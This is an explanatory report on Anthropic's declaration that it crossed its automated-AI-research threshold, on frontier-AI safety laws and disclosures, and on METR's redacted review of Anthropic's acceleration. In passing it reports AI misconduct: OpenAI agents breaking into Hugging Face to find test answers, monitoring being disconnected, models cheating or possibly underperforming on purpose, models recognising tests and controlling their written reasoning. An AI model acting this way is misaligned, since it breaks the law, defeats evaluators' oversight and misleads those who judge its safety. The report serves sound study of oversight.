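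The arithmetic is easier on Anthropic's index, the AECI, because steady progress adds about the same number of points every year. In April, Anthropic estimated its earlier pace at 15.5 points a year. If that were the right baseline, the pace would have to double to 31 points a year.

Anthropic warns that doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the overall pace of progress. In the earlier example of a company that gets half of its progress from research, research would have to go three times as fast to do that, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

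Anthropic's rate of progress has to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Its progress sped up in 2025, and in its August risk report Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused this. This allows the faster pace of 2025 to count towards the baseline, which makes a doubling harder to reach. If AI had caused much of the speed-up, the baseline would have to come from the slower years before it.

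The remaining conditions require judgement. It must be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic doesn't need to prove that AI caused the doubling. This low standard is sensible for a warning threshold because the danger could grow before Anthropic separated the causes.

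### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic went from denying that it had met this threshold to declaring that it had. Zinner quotes most of the statements, and thezvi gives the figure from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Threshold not met; leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
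| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First public amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold; it had missed such an acceleration before |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
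| 10 November | Second public amendment | Threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

The August and September estimates are consistent, since one gives an upper limit of 2 and the other a lower limit of 1.5. Anthropic had also hedged in August, saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR later judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

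UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reported that Anthropic's prospectus stated on 2 November that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic removed that sentence and declared the threshold met. Between those dates, METR published its estimate of 1.9, and METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from her reading of the estimate and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that the outside review may have influenced Anthropic's decision, but the company may have been finishing its own analysis.

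The determination of 10 November doesn't mean that any Claude model can replace Anthropic's researchers or that a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Anthropic has a good reason to consider what it expects as well as what it has measured. It wrote in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend can show faster progress only after several models have come out, long after the research behind them was finished. A company that waited for the trend would learn that it needed stronger security some months too late. But outsiders find forecasts even harder to check than measurements. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions.

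Anthropic made the declaration in an unusual place, the amendment of 10 November that, according to Observer, also set the price range for its shares at $70 to $78. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 5 November, in a statement that ETV Bharat printed, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic also wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned to publish more soon.

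Anthropic's most prominent statement since then has been Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with one of these steps, a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next training run, which will start in January instead of November. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new leading model for research that makes later models more capable.

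### What meeting the threshold requires

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company says it will carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically, and reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for threats from staff or models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic can revise those goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it is failing to meet them.

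Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, calling for security that could probably withstand well-resourced attackers and controls that would stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing a model. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic itself says these measures are what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account anything less is presumably insufficient.

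Some of the stricter duties apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. For example, if a risk report covers such a model and the public version is heavily redacted, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy. But under the second route, the company's pace crosses the threshold rather than a model, and Anthropic says its newest released model has not crossed it. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic has a highly capable model yet, and so whether this duty applies.

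The remaining pause commitment has a similar gap. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only under two conditions. It must have a highly capable model, or be about to have one, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The November determination arguably satisfies the first condition. The second is much harder to satisfy, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored more than five points above Claude Opus 5 on Epoch's public index in September. The promise therefore doesn't apply in a close race between two companies, which is probably when a pause would be most valuable to everyone else. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

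### Rules that change as the models improve

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops developing models while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest.

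This is a serious argument, but it would have been just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". By 2026, however, the models had come much closer to the thresholds, so keeping the promise had become more likely to require a sacrifice.

Anthropic has revised its safety commitments more than once. In 2023, it committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that when Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic's policy required new protections once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according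 to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. By July 2026, the equivalent test was whether a model could replace the entire research staff.

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made the best case for tolerating such revisions. Nuclear plant operators can calculate the probability of reactor core damage because they know what they are looking for and have decades of practice. Nobody has statistics on AI systems that don't exist yet, and there may be no solid evidence until dangerous systems exist. He therefore wanted companies to publish vague, early commitments and improve them as they learned, as they do with products. Anthropic similarly says it writes its thresholds in words and asks for "strong arguments" because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

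Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. On Karnofsky's argument, frequent revision is a good sign when the company changes a rule because it has learned something about the risk. The February rewrite mainly responded to competition, and it weakened the company's obligations rather than making them more precise. thezvi concluded that readers should treat the result as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The next revision could be stricter, since UA.News reported that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

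Whatever the wording, the company decides whether it has met its own threshold. Anthropic's chief executive approves each risk report, which then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway. Anthropic says that outside review of these reports is still an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it, and that third parties should eventually judge all leading developers.

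Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* applies the same objection to the delayed training run. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The blog still accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

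## Where the results are published and what the law requires

Anthropic has described the pace of its research in blog posts, system cards, a risk report and a share prospectus. These documents have different readers, and the same mistake can have far more serious consequences for a company in one than in another.

### From the model card to the prospectus

The system card grew out of a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a model card of a page or two with every trained model, giving its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. A buyer could then see, for example, whether a face-analysis program made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Anthropic's system cards now run to well over 100 pages, and much of that space covers dangers that were not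 a concern with face-analysis programs.

| Document | Main readers | What it must contain | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Customers, journalists | Nothing in particular; usually a table of benchmark scores | Embarrassment; a fine if it misleads people about catastrophic risk |
| System card | Researchers, regulators, large customers | In California, summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments | A fine |
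| Risk report | Researchers, policymakers, the company's board | Whatever the company's own policy prescribes | A public correction; a fine in some cases |
| Research post | Researchers, journalists, policymakers | Nothing in particular | The same as for a launch post |
| Share prospectus | Investors | The facts and risks that matter to someone buying the shares | Lawsuits from people who bought the shares |

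When OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it divided the results between a system card and a launch post. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High for biology and cybersecurity, and that the model had not reached High for AI self-improvement. The card then covers how the model responds to harmful requests and how OpenAI restricts what the model can do on a user's computer. The last part covers the tests behind the three risk judgements and the safeguards against cyberattacks.

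In the launch post, by contrast, OpenAI led with benchmark scores for coding and computer use and put cybersecurity further down. It said it had "classified" the model as High, which sounds firmer than "treating" it as High, but added that this was a precaution. A journalist who reported only the classification would have presented a suspected ability as a demonstrated one.

### California's SB 53

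OpenAI had to publish that card. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first American safety law for the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text of the law, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives these large developers four main duties:

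- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- By the time they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
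- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage it, or whether they follow their framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

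SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety framework binding by allowing fines if the company breaks it. The company can still weaken the framework as long as it publishes its reasons, and a vaguely worded framework is harder to break.

The rule on false statements applies to interviews and blog posts as well as formal reports. A company could break it by knowingly exaggerating the danger as well as by giving false reassurance. The rule exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that the rule gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers must still summarise their risk assessments at each release, but they can stop giving candid interviews, which would be a loss to the public.

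The public documents also come late, because a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to others. METR's case for acceleration at Anthropic relied partly on models that the company hadn't released. Large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using such models internally every three months, but the public has no right to see it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this confidentiality among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

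A $1 million fine is small for these companies. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every two hours. Bad publicity and orders from large customers probably matter more to these companies.

### Has anyone broken it?

Within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

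OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

The good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so it would help OpenAI less than it might seem. A court would have to decide what the framework required on the day of the launch, and whether the explanation in the system card clarified that requirement or changed it. Only California's attorney general can bring such a case. OpenAI had previously subpoenaed the Midas Project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI said it was looking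 for ties to competitors with a similar subpoena to another group, as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

A more serious incident showed a limit of the law's reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. They cited press reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests.

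It is less clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in at another company that injures nobody counts only if it fits this fourth category. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm, which reduces the number of trivial reports to the state but may also exclude the best early warnings.

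### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025 but thought its obligations were too broad and vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's text uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, but legislators dropped whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's attorney general can seek fines for violations, and its financial regulator can make detailed rules and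 may add to what companies must publish.

Illinois' SB 315 is the first American law to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Before the governor signed the bill, Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework. But the Illinois auditor will check whether a company complies with the framework it wrote for itself, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily.

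The EU's AI Act gives regulators more information than California's law does, but gives the public less. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they only have to publish summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

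| Law | Timing | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers must describe their use of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies if later | Yearly audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
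| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | The code asks for outside tests of models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been about $138 million, so the EU has by far the largest financial threat.

### Writing for investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risk factors, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

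Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the filing misstates or omits something a reasonable investor would have considered important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Investors who sue for fraud over a blog post, however, generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Federal law protects some forecasts by companies that are already listed, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

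Leaving out a risk can therefore cost a company far more than including it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). When Anthropic wrote in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", it was partly doing what its lawyers would advise. The same words are stronger evidence of what Dario Amodei believes when he writes them in an essay he wasn't required to publish.

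A long list of risks can still understate the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and made controlling AI sound like an ordinary business problem. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The number of pages on risk is consistent with his complaint, since most of them cover matters such as competition, chip supplies and regulation.

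Anthropic's admissions about its own methods are more informative than its general warnings. In a draft Reuters saw in September, the company wrote that models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It gave no figure for its spending on safety. In the public version, it acknowledged that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgement and that its safeguards might be inadequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. Both admissions also apply to the system cards, where readers may be less likely to expect them.

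A company also has to keep its risk factors up to date. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as only possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. This may help explain why Anthropic revised its wording on the automated-research threshold twice in November.

The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that securities law is based on the assumption that the worst outcome for investors is losing money. SB 53 is concerned with public safety and does not count a fall in share prices as catastrophic damage. A statement about extinction in a prospectus can therefore come under both laws.

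### Comparing the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall. The researchers introduced new indicators, made several old ones harder and added four companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

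IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. Stanford University (2025) reported that IBM was the only company to disclose enough for outsiders to replicate its training data. IBM was transparent, but it doesn't build the models that prompted the warnings about catastrophic risk, so a high score doesn't mean that a company has disclosed much about that risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers risk more directly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. For information sharing, one company received a B+, two received a B-, and the other six received a D+ or lower. Six of the nine failed on existential safety, and none scored above a D+. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and the grades are averages of expert opinion,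 so a company could reasonably dispute its exact grade.

| Company | Place in the AI Safety Index | Answered the institute's survey | Wrote its own report for the Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | Yes | Yes (Google) |
| Meta | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 5 | Yes | Not covered |
| Alibaba (China) | 6 | No | No |
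| xAI | 7 | No | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 8 | No | No |
| Mistral | 9 | No | No |

The four companies that ignored the survey also ranked lowest, while Z.ai, which answered it, came fifth. Axios named the four in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The four may do less safety work, or they may have lost marks because reviewers had less to read. Because the table can't separate these explanations, the low rankings of Alibaba and DeepSeek are weaker evidence about their safety than about their willingness to answer questions from an American institute.

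Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets anyone download its models, as do all three Chinese companies. Outsiders can then test the models themselves, a form of transparency that a system card can't replace. But they don't know what the company tested before release, and the company can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

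### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Developers have sometimes published these documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. At the time, these companies had broken at most a voluntary promise, but a large developer that did the same in California today would risk a fine.

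A report can be published on time and still be unconvincing. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent critic of AI companies, examined the safety evaluations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results showed that a model was safe, even though the models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities. Since then, companies have more often applied safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. In those cases they have to show that the safeguards work, rather than that the model is too weak to cause harm.

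STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses the missing reasoning in reports on tests for chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it describe the test questions, how hard the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, and how people did on the same tasks. They also state which results would have changed their conclusion. A company that has to state this before it sees the scores will find it harder to explain away a bad one.

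SB 53 requires only summaries, so a company can comply without answering any of these questions. Illinois will require the summaries to be machine-readable to make claims easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but a machine-readable summary can still contain unsupported conclusions.

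## How outsiders check the companies' figures

Readers of a system card or risk report usually can't tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion, because the company has most of the evidence. Outside evaluators sometimes get to see it, but their conclusions depend on how much the company shows them, and they can publish only what the company allows.

### What each kind of access allows

| What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
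|---|---|---|
| A released model | What the model can do, and whether public claims about it hold up | Whether the company has something stronger |
| A model before release | The same, but early enough to affect the release | Why the model behaves as it does |
| The model's reasoning | Whether it cheated or held back on purpose | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's argument follows from its evidence | Whether the company left evidence out |
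| Internal data and staff interviews | How fast the company is improving, and some of the likely causes | Whatever the company declines to share |

Evaluators with access only to released models can still check whether a published figure measures what people think it does. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model's score on that benchmark therefore overstates how much usable work the model does.

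An evaluator who tests a model before release sees roughly what customers will see later. The main advantage of testing early is time, since the company can still add safeguards or postpone the launch.

Evaluators can learn more if they also read the model's reasoning, the notes it writes while working through a problem. A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model was trying. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also found many cases of cheating in the same review. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions as well, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

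This evidence gets weaker if models learn to control what they write in their reasoning. In April 2026, METR reported that a small amount of extra training raised the average rate at which four models controlled their reasoning on request from 2.9% to 8.8%. The rate is still low, but the increase means evaluators need to know how the company trained a model as well as what the model wrote.

An evaluator with access to internal documents can check the company's argument. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of this kind of checking, and METR conceded that its own practices would not be adequate if a developer tried to game the review.

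METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report in March and criticised its reasoning in several places. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic about the tests of whether the model behaves as intended. Good behaviour on these tests would be less reassuring if the model could recognise them as tests. In November, METR's researchers compared 19 tests of this kind with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

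### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with deeper access to research records than any company had given it before. Anthropic had begun arranging the study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat printed.

The public version of METR's report gives only a summary of the data, which thezvi quotes. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's methods used that computing power. It also saw headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys by team, and internal documents on research that models had done autonomously. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics agreed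 in advance with Anthropic, excluding the most sensitive topics.

Two Anthropic researchers helped throughout by collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from many misunderstandings, but it also meant that much of what METR learned about Anthropic came through two of its employees. According to The Indian Express, METR called its "pipeline of information" relatively narrow and reported that Anthropic had denied a small number of its data requests.

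METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's own capability index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the 95% interval because it also reflects METR's doubts about what the scores measure and how to interpret the other evidence.

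Most of the METR staff who worked on the study came to think that a doubling was likely, but considerable uncertainty and disagreement remained, according to a METR passage that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising in principle, because each further gain tends to be harder and progress depends heavily on computing power. Something else would have to grow remarkably fast to offset both. The result is a little more credible because METR wasn't trying to confirm its own prediction.

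METR also repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Rodriguez reported that almost every version still gave a figure of around two, which makes it unlikely that the result came from one odd score or one choice of method.

### Why unreleased models matter

METR's data included three unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express. All three were better than any model the public had seen. Unreleased models like these account for the gap between Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 and METR's 1.9.

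A few extra months of data can make a big difference to this kind of estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score of a company's best model rises by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 30 points a year afterwards. The score is 7.5 points above the old trend six months after the change, and 15 points above it after a year. Each score has a margin of error of about five points either way, similar to the one Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 5.

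An analyst whose newest model dates from the sixth month sees a gap only slightly larger than the margin of error, which a single unusually good model could explain. Adding models from the ninth and twelfth months shows that the gap keeps widening, which a single jump can't explain.

The public was in roughly the same position as the first analyst. In May, Todd thought that Anthropic might be starting to accelerate, but that it was too early to tell. In November, thezvi accepted that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but he thought the internal models ruled this out.

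Analysts usually plot public models by release date, but an unreleased model has only the date its training finished. An analyst who mixed the two would plot the unreleased models too early, making recent progress look faster than it was. This error matters most when the trend covers only a year.

### Looking for the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but it also did so before October 2025, so the old trend already includes the gains from that growth. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster, and METR could check this directly because it had Anthropic's figures for each kind of training.

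Other explanations remain, such as new staff, better data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez writes that these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. The argument is stronger against a single breakthrough than against hiring, because a breakthrough's benefits may run out while new researchers keep contributing. METR had Anthropic's headcount data and could look into this, but readers can't follow how it did so.

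METR roughly guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, Infobae reported. METR called the share very uncertain. If Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. By this simple calculation, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The published case that AI caused the acceleration relies partly on timing. The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours at a time. But METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so the timing can't support much of the argument. METR's view that AI's contribution has grown since then matters more, and it relies more on evidence from inside the company.

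Anthropic's researchers gave METR some of this evidence in interviews. One said that people had found promising research directions because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Staff also told METR that Claude was still mostly an assistant but had shown early signs of doing significant research on its own in several parts of the training process. AI could plausibly speed up the company in these ways, but the interviews don't show by how much.

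METR gave little weight to the informal Slack polls in which staff put their average gain at around 12 times. Its survey of 349 technical workers, summarised on its research page, found a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and it doubted even that figure. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because METR's respondents worked in many places and used models from early 2026. METR concluded only that the interviews and polls were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.

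### Reasons the figure could be wrong

METR thought 1.9 could be too high because the AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, and models may be improving more slowly at work that nobody can score automatically. An unusually slow baseline period could also inflate the ratio.

The figure could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a one-year average would partly hide. The AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not started rising much faster even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

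Rodriguez reports a more specific objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Excluding that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Ord's figure is below METR's 95% interval but within METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3. This can happen because a statistical interval usually accounts for scatter around the type of trend the analyst chose, but not for the possibility that another type fits better. With only a year of data after the change, it is hard to tell a steeper line from a jump followed by a slightly steeper line.

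Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. He may well be right, since METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But Ord can't examine that evidence, so a reader who accepts his point about the scores still has to decide how far to trust METR on the rest.

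The speed-up also looks smaller when one compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with its own earlier ones. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic had been catching up or because it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had tuned theirs.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, including information that supported METR's conclusions. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material.

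Redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR admitted that the report did not achieve what it calls transparency about the evidence, and that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Readers can't compare the missing evidence with other sources or draw their own conclusions from it. This is a particular problem because much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, and another competent group might have reached a figure of 1.5 from the same documents.

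The forecast for the coming year is even harder to check. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so outside experts can't check whether METR missed one.

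In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He thought Anthropic had got the trade-off right, but said the company was still weighing it. He cited commercial secrecy and said that naming the causes would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", worsening the risks that worried METR.

The roadmap argument is convincing as a reason to redact the causes of the speed-up, since a competitor could copy a training method. It is less convincing as a reason to redact the size of the speed-up, because knowing that a rival is moving 1.9 times as fast doesn't tell a company how to do the same. METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. Some of these may be hard to separate from the methods behind them, since a breakdown by type of training could show competitors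 where to look.

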